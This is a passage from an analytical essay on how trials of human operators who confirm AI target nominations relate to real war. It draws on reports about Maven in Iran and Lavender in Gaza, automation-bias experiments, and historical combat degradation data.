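Both figures assume that the operators do nothing else. If they spend a quarter of each hour on handovers, radio calls and breaks, the 3 minutes becomes 2 minutes 15 seconds. If instead two operators must confirm each nomination separately, the 3 minutes becomes 90 seconds.

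Nominations also tend to arrive in bursts. Suppose 60 of the hour's 80 arrive in the first 15 minutes, perhaps because a drone has flown over a vehicle park, and the other 20 arrive over the remaining 45 minutes. Operators who spend 3 minutes on each will clear 20 during the burst and have 40 waiting when it ends. The last of those will wait half an hour, by which time a mobile launcher may have left and a civilian lorry may have parked in its place. Operators who keep up with the burst instead will have only one minute for each of those 60 nominations, three-quarters of the hour's total, even though the average for the hour is still 3 minutes.

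Queues can form even without a burst. If nominations arrive at random and checks average 2 minutes but vary widely in length, the standard queueing formula (Erlang C) gives an average wait of 34 seconds for four operators at 80 nominations an hour. At 110 an hour, the average wait rises to about 5 minutes, even though four operators can clear 120 an hour.

A trial that presents each case only after the participant has finished the previous one never produces a queue, so it can't show whether operators would rush, let nominations go stale or approve some without looking at them.

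The accuracy lost to a shorter check is hard to predict because operators don't gather evidence at a steady rate. Psychologists often model quick decisions as a steady accumulation of noisy evidence, with sensitivity (d′) growing as the square root of time. Under that model, an operator with a d′ of 2 after 3 minutes would have about 0.8 after 30 seconds and, with no bias either way, would accept 34% of false nominations instead of 16%. But most of what a single picture can reveal probably comes in the first few seconds, and the next real gain comes from opening another source. Accuracy might therefore barely fall until operators no longer have time to open another source, and then fall sharply.

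### Strikes per day in Iran

US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, about 42 an hour, or one every 86 seconds. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports more than 13,000 within 38 days, about 340 a day. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives 13,000 by the one-month mark, about 430 a day. Both rates fall within the 300 to 500 a day after three weeks that Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) attributes to the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The armed forces know how many targets they struck, but they also have an interest in reporting a large number.

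None of these figures gives the rate at which people confirmed nominations. According to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, the US military compiled its list of fixed targets over decades, and human reviewers would look at targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Much of the checking for the first day could therefore have happened long before it. A count of strikes also leaves out rejected nominations, and calculating the rate requires the number of reviewers as well.

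The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) provides better evidence of haste. On 28 February, two American missiles struck a school in Minab and killed more than 150 people. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation said the order for an overwhelming assault had compressed the time for finalising targets. Preparing target lists had taken staff hours in past conflicts, but Maven cut much of that work to several minutes. The officials had direct knowledge, but they are unnamed and the Pentagon has not released its report. The "several minutes" refers to work on the lists, not the time spent on each target.

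Other descriptions of speed are vaguer. The Washington Institute reports that Admiral Cooper said AI had cut processes from hours or days to seconds, but this could refer to computation rather than human checks. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review targets, but he gave no figure and was commenting from outside the operation.

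A targeting process can become faster without reducing the time spent on analysis. According to CSIS, Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend about 3% of their time analysing data and 97% gathering it. At that ratio, a target that took 100 minutes would have received 3 minutes of analysis. If software cut the gathering from 97 minutes to 7, the whole process would be ten times faster with the same 3 minutes of analysis. A speed-up could also involve less analysis, and published figures for the whole process can't be used to tell which happened.

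A longer look at the same screen might not have saved the school either. An intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site by 2019 but recorded them in a system that didn't feed the main targeting database, the Los Angeles Times reports. Reviewers who didn't compare old and new satellite photographs would have had little reason to doubt the listing, according to Albergotti. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes an optional step called target vetting, which checks the underlying intelligence, and says it is unclear whether anyone did this before the strikes. A trial of this kind of error would have to let participants skip such a step when they are busy, because a shorter time limit on a single picture wouldn't reproduce the error.

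Staff cuts had also reduced the number of people who might have caught the mistake. US Central Command's civilian harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, according to the Los Angeles Times. If the team had tried to review 1,000 targets over five 12-hour days, ten people could have spent 36 minutes on each target, while one person would have had less than 4 minutes. No member of the team reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders didn't involve the team in planning.

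### Twenty people in the 18th Airborne Corps

The 18th Airborne Corps, an American formation that deploys at short notice, developed its version of Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, reports that a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's cell for urgent targets, which had more than 2,000 staff. Her evidence comes from observing one exercise and interviewing people who built or used the system. The interviewees were well informed, but many had a stake in the system's success.

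The hundredfold difference in Probasco's comparison is in the number of staff, but *What is Human in Judgment?* cites her for the claim that units using Maven cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100. The comparison doesn't include a false confirmation rate, and the exercises used practice targets, so the Maven cell could have matched the older cell's output while making more or fewer mistakes.

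Army leaders hope that firing units will eventually make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting both the targets they choose and those they dismiss. If a cell of 20 people shared that work equally, each decision would get 72 seconds, or 36 if only ten of them were confirming targets. It would be a mistake to cite this goal as an achieved rate. The XVIII Airborne Corps held a "1,000 Decisions an hour" exercise in June 2023, but the purpose was to make sure its data were ready, according to the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*. The same article presents approval of a sensitive target within two hours as an achievement. One corps may therefore need trials at both speeds, since a sensitive target and a tank in open country go through different checks.

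### The 20 seconds in Gaza

The best-known figure for time per decision is 20 seconds. "B.", an Israeli intelligence officer, told the magazine +972 that he would spend this long on each target before authorising a bombing when he worked with Lavender, an Israeli system that marks people as suspected militants. According to the +972 report, as quoted by Longreads (2024), the army did not require officers to thoroughly examine the raw intelligence or why the machine had marked someone. In the longer quotation in Common Dreams, B. says officers at first checked whether the machine had made a mistake, but later checked only that the target was a man.

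Repetition by many outlets doesn't make the figure better supported. UPI (2024) credits the same words to officers who spoke to the *Guardian*, so the figure looks like one person's testimony about one stage of the war. The Conversation reports second-hand that another Israeli intelligence source said it was not feasible for a human to review every AI-generated target.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) dispute this account. According to a statement in the AI Incident Database, directives require analysts to examine targets independently and verify that each one meets the legal definitions. An Israeli spokesman told UPI that an intelligence officer and a field commander must also approve every target. The IDF says the claim that its systems select targets autonomously is completely false, but this doesn't address how long B. took, because he also described a human approving each target.

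A footnote in *What is Human in Judgment?* supports the army's account of timing. Citing a 2024 article by Dwoskin, it says that reports of decisions within seconds were probably incorrect. It also says that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. B.'s account is first-hand but anonymous, while the official statements come from an interested party and describe what analysts are supposed to do. Both could be true. Twenty seconds is a plausible pace for some officers during part of the war, but there is no good basis for treating it as typical of the Israeli military.

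B. said he did dozens of targets a day. If he is right, the number of targets alone didn't force him to be so quick, since 60 checks of 20 seconds each take only 20 minutes. The simplest reading is that officers checked quickly because their orders allowed it and they had come to trust the machine, though B.'s other duties may have filled the day, or commanders may have wanted each approval immediately. A trial with a 20-second limit would impose a pace that these officers had apparently adopted themselves. To find out whether operators drift towards 20 seconds, a trial has to let them choose how long to spend, preferably over several weeks.

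What reviewers checked may have mattered more than how long they took. A reviewer who checks only that the target is male will reject women but approve every man the machine has wrongly marked as a militant, whether he takes 20 seconds or an hour. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* relays +972's claim that the army considered a misidentification rate of about 10% tolerable.

### Comparing real rates with trials

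Most of the trials with a time limit are faster than anything reported from a targeting unit:

| Task | Time | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive targets, 18th Airborne Corps | Up to 2 hours | Whole approval process in an exercise |
| 1,000 decisions an hour, 18th Airborne Corps | 72 seconds | A goal, if 20 people share the work |
| Lavender targets in Gaza | 20 seconds | One officer's disputed account |
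| Australian video clips | About 20 seconds | Length of each clip |
| West Point aircraft | 7 or 10 seconds | Time limit |
| French satellite images | 5 seconds | Time limit |
| American rifle drill | 1 second | Time each figure was visible |

The trials are not necessarily harder, because a drawing of an aircraft takes less time to judge than a file of intercepted calls. A fairer comparison is the time available divided by the time people take when unhurried. If analysts normally need 2 minutes for a nomination and have 30 seconds, the ratio is a quarter. A trial could match that ratio by allowing 3 seconds for pictures that normally take 12. This only works if hurried people skip the same steps in both tasks. Hurried analysts might skip checking a second source, but a trial that shows a single picture may not have one.

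The trials are also very short. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, according to *What is Human in Judgment?*, while American forces kept up their strikes on Iran for 38 days. During sustained operations, operators lose sleep, gain practice and get bored, and they may come to feel that they know the machine, a feeling nobody can develop in 12 minutes.

### Workload and imperfect advice

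Hurried people might follow a machine more often because agreeing with it is quicker than checking it. Rice and Keller (2009), in *Automation Reliance under Time Pressure*, found that people depended more on an automated aid when they had less time. This can improve overall accuracy and still be dangerous. Someone who accepts every nomination from a machine that is right nine times in ten will be correct 90% of the time, but with a false confirmation rate of 100%. The hurried operator in the earlier example, with a d′ of 0.8 and no bias, would be correct only 66% of the time but catch two-thirds of the false nominations. If a trial reported only overall accuracy, the first person would appear to perform better.

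*Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007) came closer to military work. Its 18 laboratory volunteers decided which friendly unit should engage which enemy unit. Some had an aid that only organised the information, and others had one that recommended decisions. The aids were correct either 60% or 80% of the time.

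When the more reliable aid made a mistake, participants' accuracy suffered more if the aid had been recommending decisions than if it had only been organising information. With the less reliable aid, both kinds of support led participants into error. This is relevant to targeting software because a target nomination is a recommendation. The result suggests that a mostly reliable system could leave operators worse prepared for its mistakes, particularly if they can't easily inspect the evidence.

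The experiment did not vary workload. It included no false nominations, so a mistake meant sending the wrong unit against a real enemy. The experiment supports a prediction about the direction of an effect, but not an estimate of the false confirmation rate in a busy headquarters.

An older experiment, reported in Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), did vary the number of tasks. Volunteers used a flight simulation on a computer while an automated system checked for faults. They caught the system's failures efficiently when monitoring was their only task, but became poor at noticing them when they also had to steer and manage fuel, if the system's reliability stayed constant. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a related finding from a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016) that people made more automation bias errors with consistently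 accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied.

These results suggest a problem with testing operators on confirmation alone. Real operators also answer messages, brief commanders and keep track of friendly forces. A trial that removes those duties will probably understate false confirmations, and so will a trial with an unusually high share of false nominations.

The 2025 experiment on task load and decision referrals was based on the assumption that people get worse as their load increases, and examined which cases a machine should refer to a person and which it should settle itself. The participants classified the referred cases from scratch, so the experiment didn't measure how often they accepted bad advice. Referral is still relevant to tempo, because referring 80 of 480 cases would restore 3 minutes per case for each of four operators. But no person would see the other 400, so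 a false confirmation rate for the 80 would describe only a sixth of the decisions.

### Rules of engagement as a criterion

Rules of engagement are orders that state when force may be used and against what. Many in effect set the operator's criterion.

In this example, each nomination gives the operator evidence with a total score. Scores average 0 for non-targets and 2 for true targets, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, which gives a d′ of 2. The operator confirms any nomination that scores above a threshold set by the rules. The last two columns below assume 1,000 nominations, of which 100 are false.

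| Rules | Threshold | True nominations accepted | False nominations accepted | Real targets missed | Wrong acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1.5 | 69% | 7% | 278 | 7 |
| Medium | 1.0 | 84% | 16% | 143 | 16 |
| Permissive | 0.5 | 93% | 31% | 60 | 31 |

Moving the threshold from 1.0 to 0.5 nearly doubles the false confirmation rate, from 16% to 31%, although the operator's ability to read images is unchanged. (Earlier sections measure the criterion c from the midpoint between the two averages, so these thresholds correspond to c values of 0.5, 0 and −0.5.) A trial under the medium rules would therefore be a poor guide to a war fought under the permissive ones, even if it had the right people and software and a realistic level of fear.

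Trial designers can partly avoid this problem by asking operators to rate their confidence on a scale from "certainly not a target" to "certainly a target". Treating each point on the scale as the cutoff for acceptance gives a series of hit and false alarm rates from the same decisions. An analyst can then read off the false confirmation rate for accepting 93% of true targets. The method assumes that operators would rank possible targets in the same order under real rules, and the analyst still has to predict where those rules would set the cutoff. Giving half of the operators strict rules and half permissive rules would test this directly.

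Some rules change the evidence available as well as the decision threshold. An order to obtain a second source adds evidence and can raise d′, while an order that makes a man's voice sufficient proof removes evidence. The same rule can also have different effects in different places, because positive identification is easier in an empty desert than in a crowded city. The IDF argues similarly, in reply to criticism of its bombing in Gaza, that the same rules produce different outcomes in different circumstances. Whether or not this justifies the bombing, it is a good reason to report a trial's terrain and images along with its rules.

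Commanders can also change the machine's threshold, as they did with Lavender if the account in *What is Human in Judgment?* is correct. Suppose a lower threshold raises the flow from 80 nominations an hour, 8 of them false, to 160, 48 of them false. If the operators still accept 16% of the false ones, wrong acceptances will rise from about 1.3 an hour to 7.7. The time for each nomination also falls from 3 minutes to 90 seconds, so the 16% probably won't hold. Lowering the threshold therefore changes the mix of nominations, the workload and perhaps the operators' idea of how much evidence is enough.

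### When a side is losing

Written rules leave room for judgment, and the state of the war can affect how people use it. Roblyer tested this in his 2009 doctoral dissertation at Texas A&M University, *When Do Their Casualties Count?* Drawing on prospect theory, which holds that people take greater risks when they see themselves as facing a loss, he predicted that decision makers would weigh the same target and expected civilian deaths differently depending on whether their side was winning or losing.

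In two experiments, military officers and civilian defence staff decided whether to support a planned attack. The experiments varied the value of the target, the estimated civilian casualties and whether participants read that their forces were winning or losing. In one experiment everyone received a fixed set of information, while the other also measured how much information participants used.

Participants were more willing to attack when the target was valuable and when few civilians were at risk. In the hardest cases, where both the value of the target and the expected casualties were high, participants who believed their side was losing were less sensitive to civilian harm and more likely to support the attack.

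Roblyer then looked for the same pattern in records of the second Intifada, the Palestinian uprising that began in 2000. He compared the deadliness and location of Palestinian attacks in Israel with the number of civilians killed in Israeli operations. The effect of being on the losing side generally held across all six years of data. These records are unusually helpful for judging external validity, because most targeting experiments have no wartime data for comparison.

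The records are weaker evidence of cause than the experiments are. A deadly attack in Israel might make officials more tolerant of civilian deaths, but it might also lead to more operations, in more crowded places and against people harder to reach. Any of these operational changes could raise the number of civilians killed even if nobody's standards changed. Agreement between the experiments and the records makes Roblyer's explanation more believable without ruling out the others.

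A targeting trial could include this kind of pressure by adding a few lines to the briefing. It would also need some hard cases, since the effect didn't appear in the easy ones. Most trial briefings describe only the immediate mission, not how the war is going, so participants have to imagine that or ignore it. If operators on a losing side also demand less evidence that a target is genuine, trials with these briefings will understate false confirmations in a desperate war. Extending Roblyer's result to identification errors is a guess, though, because his participants were weighing harm to civilians, not trying to spot a false nomination.

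Pressure can also arise on a side that expects to win. According to the Los Angeles Times, the urgency before the strikes on Iran came from a demand for an overwhelming assault, not from fear of defeat. That kind of pressure works through tempo and through what commanders praise, and prospect theory explains little of it.

### Identification and proportionality

Identification errors are mistakes of fact, such as listing the Minab school as a naval facility, whereas proportionality is a matter of judgment on which people can disagree even when they agree on every fact. Fortune (2024) reports a claim that the Israeli military decided to accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths in strikes on junior Hamas operatives. If that is true, it explains many civilian deaths without any misidentification. A false confirmation rate would not count a strike on a real operative as an error, even if it killed 15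 bystanders.

Trial organisers can prepare an answer key for identifying targets but not for judging proportionality. In *Unreliable Protection*, Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues (2020) asked experts about hypothetical attacks and found little agreement on how much harm to civilians was proportionate. If experts disagree this much, an organiser who scores strike approvals as right or wrong is mostly measuring whether participants share the organiser's view of what is proportionate.

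Mixing the two judgments can also make operators look better at spotting false targets than they are. Suppose a trial contains 20 false nominations and the operator recognises 10 of them. Five of the other 10 are close to civilians, and the operator rejects four of those because of the likely harm, while still believing the targets are real. The trial records 14 rejections, a catch rate of 70%. With no civilians nearby, or under rules that allow more casualties, the same operator would reject only the 10 recognised as false, or 50%.

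Trials should ask operators first whether the object is what the machine claims, and then whether they would approve the strike. The false confirmation rate should be calculated from the first answer. The second is still worth recording, because in real operations a refusal for any reason protects whoever is at the location, but it can't be applied to a war with different rules about civilian harm. The Israeli replica experiments, in which greater expected harm made participants warier of the AI's intelligence, would be easier to apply to identification if participants had answered the two questions separately.

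### Accountability

People who expect to explain their decisions may check a machine more carefully. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) tested this with students on a simulated flight task. Students who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation bias errors. They were less likely to miss events the automation failed to report, or to follow its instructions when better information contradicted them.

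The result doesn't clearly hold for professionals. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, studied 25 commercial airline pilots in a simulator and found that telling them they were accountable made no clear difference. But pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. Professionals may already feel responsible before a trial begins, in which case telling them they are accountable adds little. The researchers did not randomly assign that sense of responsibility, though, so more careful pilots may have been more likely to report it.

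Operators' decisions also depend on what they are accountable for. Feldstein told O'Connor that armed forces use targeting systems mainly to produce as many potential targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. An operator whose commander counts strikes has a reason to accept doubtful nominations. In a trial, the same operator answers to researchers who count mistakes, and recruiting more experienced operators wouldn't remove that difference.

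Accountability for accuracy also requires someone to find out what the strike hit. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards. If nobody does, operators may know that a wrong acceptance will never be discovered.

It can also be unclear whether a person or the software is responsible for a check. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, according to the Los Angeles Times, while Palantir says that identifying such problems is not its responsibility. An operator who believes the software has already checked the date of the evidence has little reason to check it again. To reproduce this misunderstanding, a trial would have to give participants the same briefing, manuals and rumours about the software as the unit has, without first explaining exactly what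 it does not check.

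## What comparisons with combat records show

Nearly all the trials described so far took place where nobody could die, and their designers could only guess how much that changed the results. Military analysts have a method for replacing the guess with an estimate. They measure a task in field trials, reconstruct the same task from records of real battles, correct for the differences they know about, and attribute the remaining gap to battle. (Roblyer's check against Intifada records was looser, since it looked only for the same pattern.)

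The combat degradation factor is the ratio of performance in a trial to performance in battle. For example, 20 riflemen defending a ridge in a trial might hit 40 of 60 attackers. If records of a similar attack, against the same number of defenders with similar rifles, show that rifle fire hit 5 attackers, the factor is 40/5, or 8.

The factor includes the effect of everything the analyst failed to correct for. If the real attackers had artillery support and the analyst forgot to allow for it, the artillery's effect will look like an effect of fear.

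The American military historian Trevor Dupuy argued in *Military History and Validation of Combat Models* (1990) that exercises, proving-ground tests and field experiments all lack fear in a lethal environment, which he considered the most important component of combat. He conceded that battle records are incomplete, biased and often contradictory, but thought they still contain more accurate information about battle than any exercise. The Army's experiments of the 1950s support his point about fear, since soldiers who trusted the Army to keep them safe mostly enjoyed the explosions.

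Dupuy also described a case in which analysts dismissed the historical record. In the early 1960s, analysts at NATO's military headquarters tested a computer model called ATLAS against the German invasion of Western Europe in 1940. In the simulation, the Allies, who had more and better tanks, finished on the Rhine. After the analysts adjusted the model, the Allies reached Berlin. The analysts concluded that the historical example was worthless because weapons had changed so much. Dupuy thought the model had failed because it could not represent German strategy or the difference in how well the two sides fought.

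### Rowland's factor of 7 to 10

The best-known combat degradation factor comes from David Rowland of the British Defence Operational Analysis Establishment. British field exercises used weapons that fired harmless laser beams and sensors that registered hits. According to Dupuy, defensive rifle fire stopped almost every attack in these exercises, although attacks often succeeded in real wars. Rowland then examined records of more than 100 small battles from the Boer War and the two World Wars, and found that effectiveness was lower in combat than in the exercises by a factor of 7 to 10.

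Dupuy gave two incompatible accounts of what this sevenfold to tenfold loss is measured from. In his 1990 paper, it comes on top of a "comparable" loss between the proving ground and the field. In a separate discussion of fatigue, he wrote that small arms in combat had one-seventh to one-tenth of their theoretical effectiveness, which would make the factor of 7 to 10 the whole loss. A weapon that could in theory achieve 100 hits would achieve 1 or 2 in battle by the first account and 10 to 14 by the second.

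The first account is probably right. Rowland was trying to explain why exercise results differed from history, and Dupuy says they differed even after analysts had allowed for the loss between proving ground and field. A factor that already included this loss would leave much of the difference unexplained. *The effect of combat degradation on the urban battle* (1991), a follow-up to the earlier study of rural battles, also compares real combat with field trials. That fits the first account but doesn't prove it, because the two studies may not have used the same baseline.

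For targeting trials, the first account implies that even a good field exercise overstates performance by a factor of 7 to 10, while the second implies that a realistic exercise may already reflect much of the loss.

Dupuy's conclusion that exercises are useless for validating combat models goes too far, because an error of constant size is easy to correct. If exercises always overstated effectiveness by a factor between 7 and 10, dividing their results by 8.4 would give an answer within about 20% of the truth. Dupuy himself accepted a model if its predicted casualty rates, averaged over five battles, came within a factor of 1.5 of the historical average. The difficulty is that "7 to 10" seems to describe averages over many battles, and the factor in any one battle could be very different.

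### Soldiers who did not fire

According to Dupuy, Rowland did not try to explain why effectiveness fell so much. Dupuy noticed that one-seventh is close to a famous figure from S.L.A. Marshall, the US Army's chief historian in Europe during the Second World War, who claimed that only 15% of American infantrymen fired their weapons in combat. Historians have since shown that Marshall had neither the time nor the opportunity to conduct the interviews he cited. Dupuy accepted that Marshall's claim lacked solid data but still believed it was roughly right.

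Even if Marshall was right, his figure and Rowland's measure different things. Marshall's is the share of soldiers who fired, while Rowland's measures what their fire achieved. If 15% of soldiers fired and shot as well as they did in exercises, that alone would reduce effectiveness by a factor of about 7.

The idea that many soldiers contribute little has better support than Marshall's. *Modelling the mobile land battle* (1999) reviews historical evidence that only a modest proportion of weapon crews take a fully active part in battle. Some others contribute occasionally, and some not at all. The proportions differ fairly consistently between armies, and the less effective crews tend to do somewhat more in attack than in defence. The 1991 paper on urban battles adds the effect of surrender. Soldiers who keep their heads down or surrender lower their side's effectiveness without misidentifying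 anyone.

A false confirmation rate would not show such a loss. The operator in the first section accepts 2 of the 20 false nominations among 200. If fear cut that operator's output to one-eighth, the operator would handle 25 nominations per session, including 2 or 3 false ones, and would accept one false nomination every four sessions. The false confirmation rate would still be 10%.

An average can also hide large differences between people. *Human Behavior and Performance as Essential Ingredients in Realistic Modeling of Combat* (Military Operations Research Society, 1989) summarizes an experiment that exposed military volunteers to an infectious disease. Biochemical tests showed that all the infected volunteers were equally ill, but about one in eight performed almost as well as before, and another one in eight stopped responding to their surroundings for at least two to four hours. If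 combat affects operators as unevenly, a unit's average error rate will be a poor estimate of the error rate of the operator on duty.

One clear advantage of battle records is that they cover weeks of fighting. Dupuy used Second World War engagements to devise a rule for how exhaustion reduces a unit's effectiveness. A fresh division starts at 1.0, loses 0.05 for each consecutive day of combat and can't fall below 0.5. It regains 0.1 for each day in reserve. After ten days of fighting, a division would be half as effective and would need five days in reserve to recover. These rough figures come from a preliminary assessment that combined casualties with fatigue, so they can't be applied to operators at a screen. But a half-hour trial couldn't have produced even a rough estimate of effectiveness on the tenth day.

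### Shooting on ranges and in combat

In *Small Arms, Small Data*, Salt (2016) looked for numerical evidence of how accurately people shoot and found very little. He collected 83 data points from 19 sources. Of these, 35 came from range trials, 22 from combat, and the rest from analysts' models, police shootings and qualification tests.

The sources reported hits at different distances and on targets of different sizes, so Salt converted each figure into an angular error. The angular error is how widely shots would have to scatter around a visible, stationary target to produce the reported hit rate. He assumed that vertical and horizontal errors were equal, took the square root of the hit rate to get the chance of being on target in each direction, and found the normal curve that matched. Where a source gave no target size, he usually assumed a square half a metre wide.

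Shots generally scattered more widely in combat and police shootings than on ranges, although some range trials overlapped with both. The table below uses the trend lines that Salt fitted to his data, and its hit rates are estimates from those lines for a half-metre target. A mil is 1/6,400 of a circle.

| | Range trials | Combat |
|---|---|---|
| Angular error at 30 metres | 5.6 mils | 105 mils |
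| Angular error at 100 metres | 4.2 mils | 28 mils |
| Shots that hit at 30 metres | 75% | 0.4% |
| Shots that hit at 100 metres | 21% | 0.5% |

On these estimates, a shot in combat was about 40 times less likely to hit than a shot on a range at 100 metres, and about 180 times less likely at 30 metres. The gap is much wider than Rowland's factor, partly because Salt's baseline is a shooting range rather than a field exercise. It is broadly similar to the total loss of roughly 50 to 100 times implied by Dupuy's first account, but the data are too thin to confirm it. The gap also changes more than fourfold with distance, so it may not be safe to apply a single factor across different tasks.

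Moving closer makes hitting much easier on a range, but it hardly helped in the combat data. Salt tentatively attributes most of this difference to people shooting more hastily under stress when the enemy is near. Police shootings happen at very short distances, and in 70% of cases a 1981 New York report found no indication that officers had aligned their sights.

He also considers a less dramatic explanation, that soldiers often didn't know exactly where the enemy was. Much of the combat data comes from Australian troops in Vietnam and British troops in Malaya, who often fired into jungle where someone had just disappeared. At least 42% of the Australian ambushes took place at night. If soldiers knew an enemy's position only to within about three metres, their shots would scatter by about three metres at any distance, which is almost exactly what the combat trend line shows.

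Salt replies that the effect also appears in police shootings, which did not take place in jungles, and that it persists when he removes the data from Vietnam and Malaya. The second check is weaker than it seems, because those two sources supplied 15 data points. If all 15 describe combat, only 7 combat points remain, and the trend depends mainly on data from ranges, police shootings and models. Salt acknowledges that his data are too sparse for statistically rigorous conclusions. He also points out that fast, rough shooting can be a rational choice, because a near miss may force an enemy to take cover.

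Which explanation is right affects how to design a targeting trial. If most of the loss came from not knowing where the enemy was, a trial could reproduce something similar with poor or outdated images, without frightening anyone. But if stress caused most of the loss, a trial that relied on realistic images would still fail to reproduce most of it.

### Friendly fire in training and in war

Rifle accuracy concerns whether a shot hits. Friendly fire is closer to a false confirmation because it often involves mistaking one's own side for the enemy. Figures for friendly fire are available from both training and war.

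*Applying the National Training Center Experience* (Goldsmith, 1986) examined recordings of 83 simulated battles at the US Army's National Training Center in the California desert. Vehicles there fire coded laser beams, and a computer matches each kill, where possible, with the vehicle that fired. Goldsmith found 18 cases in which a vehicle killed another on its own side, and estimated that friendly fire caused 1% to 3% of the training units' vehicle losses.

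The computer did not identify the shooter in at least 40% of all kills. If it missed the same share of friendly-fire kills, the true number would have been about 30. The system also did not record infantry weapons.

In nine of the 18 cases, the crew could have avoided the mistake by knowing where a neighbouring unit was. In another six, they needed to know the position of a single isolated vehicle. In the remaining three, the victim was so close to the enemy that only an electronic identification device would have been sure to help. Most of these mistakes therefore came from not knowing where friendly forces were. A targeting trial that gives every operator a complete and current map would remove this source of error.

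Goldsmith also studied artillery, using logs from 116 battles. Between 3% and 4% of fire missions landed on friendly forces, while a third landed on or near the enemy. The simulation did not model gun inaccuracy, so these errors came from the system for choosing and directing fire. The friendly-fire figure is one of the few here based on a count of decisions, but it is a share of all missions. Calculating a false confirmation rate would require the number of times someone proposed firing on friendly troops and another person stopped it.

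Steinweg's *Piercing the Fog of War Surrounding Fratricide* reviewed medical studies and official medical reports from most twentieth-century wars and found that friendly fire consistently caused 10% to 15% of casualties. The generally accepted figure had been less than 2%. Goldsmith's training-centre rate of 1% to 3% would have suggested that the centre reproduced combat well if the older figure were right, but it looks much too low compared with Steinweg's. Steinweg also found a rate much higher than 2% in data from three training centres, and identified three different ways of calculating it.

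Goldsmith's percentage covers vehicles hit by other vehicles, while Steinweg's covers human casualties, so dividing 10–15% by 1–3% would not give a valid degradation factor for identification. The definitions also differ. CALL's *Introduction and Historical Perspective*, from the US Army's centre for lessons learned, uses a definition that requires the death or injury of friendly personnel, while Goldsmith's includes fire that lands near friendly troops and only frightens them.

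Both percentages also depend on how many losses the enemy causes. If a unit loses 200 vehicles, 4 of them to its own side, friendly fire accounts for 2% of losses. Against a weaker enemy that destroys only 26 vehicles, the same 4 mistakes account for 13%. A strong opposing force in training could therefore make a unit's identification look better than it is.

Neither kind of record includes the number of times a crew had a friendly vehicle in its sights and correctly held fire, so neither can give a catch rate. The two Patriot accidents of 2003 were closer to false confirmations by an air defence crew, but calculating a rate would also require the number of friendly aircraft that crews correctly did not fire on.

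### From firing a rifle to confirming a target

Rowland's factor shows that an exercise with real soldiers, real ground and a good simulation of weapons can still overstate performance severalfold. Anyone who uses a field exercise in a safety case should therefore have to explain why its error rate would hold in war. The factor supports little more than that for operators who confirm targets. It describes people under fire, many of whom may not have been shooting at all, and it measures how much they achieved, which can fall even if their judgement does not change. An error rate also cannot simply be multiplied by the factor, because a rate of 20% would become 160%.

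People can also perform better in real work than in a test. Gur and colleagues (2008) found that radiologists performed better in the clinic than in a reader study, an experiment in which doctors interpret images for research.

In some respects, a radiologist's work is closer to a confirming operator's than a rifleman's is. The radiologist studies an image in a quiet room, looks for something that is usually absent, and knows that a mistake could kill someone. In a reader study, the answers affect no patient, so some participants may try less hard. Operators might likewise take more care over a real strike than a practice one, in which case a trial would overstate the false confirmation rate.

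The comparison with radiology is also limited because an enemy may use decoys, and a military may change its standard of evidence when it is losing a war. Radiologists work in a familiar routine, while an operator may receive new software a few weeks before a campaign. The radiology result seems most relevant to a rested team in a secure headquarters with time to check each nomination, and least relevant to a team that is short of sleep or under missile attack. Rowland's result can't settle the question for either team, so it remains uncertain whether the false confirmation rate measured in a trial is too high or too low.

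### What records leave out

A trial's organisers decide which attacks take place, but in war commanders prefer to attack where they expect to win and may call off an attack that looks hopeless. Combat records will therefore include many attacks on weak defences, and attackers will seem to do better than they would against a typical defence. This could explain part of the disagreement that prompted Rowland's study. The same bias may distort his factor less if he compared battles with similar numbers of defenders and weapons, but he could not have corrected for weaknesses that attackers noticed and nobody recorded.

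Records of identification errors also omit the errors that nobody discovered. Friendly fire is relatively likely to be discovered, since the victims' own army counts its dead. A strike on a school that kills more than 150 people will also attract attention. But if an operator mistakes a farmer's lorry on an empty road for a missile launcher and destroys it, the attacking force may record a destroyed launcher.

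Even a known error can be hard to explain afterwards. Gadsden and Outteridge (2006) discuss the problems of working out the root causes of friendly fire from historical incidents, and the barriers that stop countries from sharing their data. If an operator confirmed the target, a useful record would have to show what was on the screen, what other sources were available and how long the operator looked. Witnesses are unlikely to remember all of that, and the operator may have reasons not to report it.

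Targeting software could log most of this automatically. After a campaign, an armed force could draw a random sample of accepted nominations and ask people outside the targeting chain to find out what each object really was. Random selection would include strikes that nobody had complained about.

The investigators would also have to sample the rejected nominations. In the first section's example, a perfect investigation of only the accepted nominations would find an error rate of 1.2%. To calculate the false confirmation rate of 10%, they would have to establish that 18 of the 27 rejected nominations were false. Those objects may have driven away months earlier, and nobody would have had a reason to keep watching them.

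## Field exercises that reproduce combat conditions

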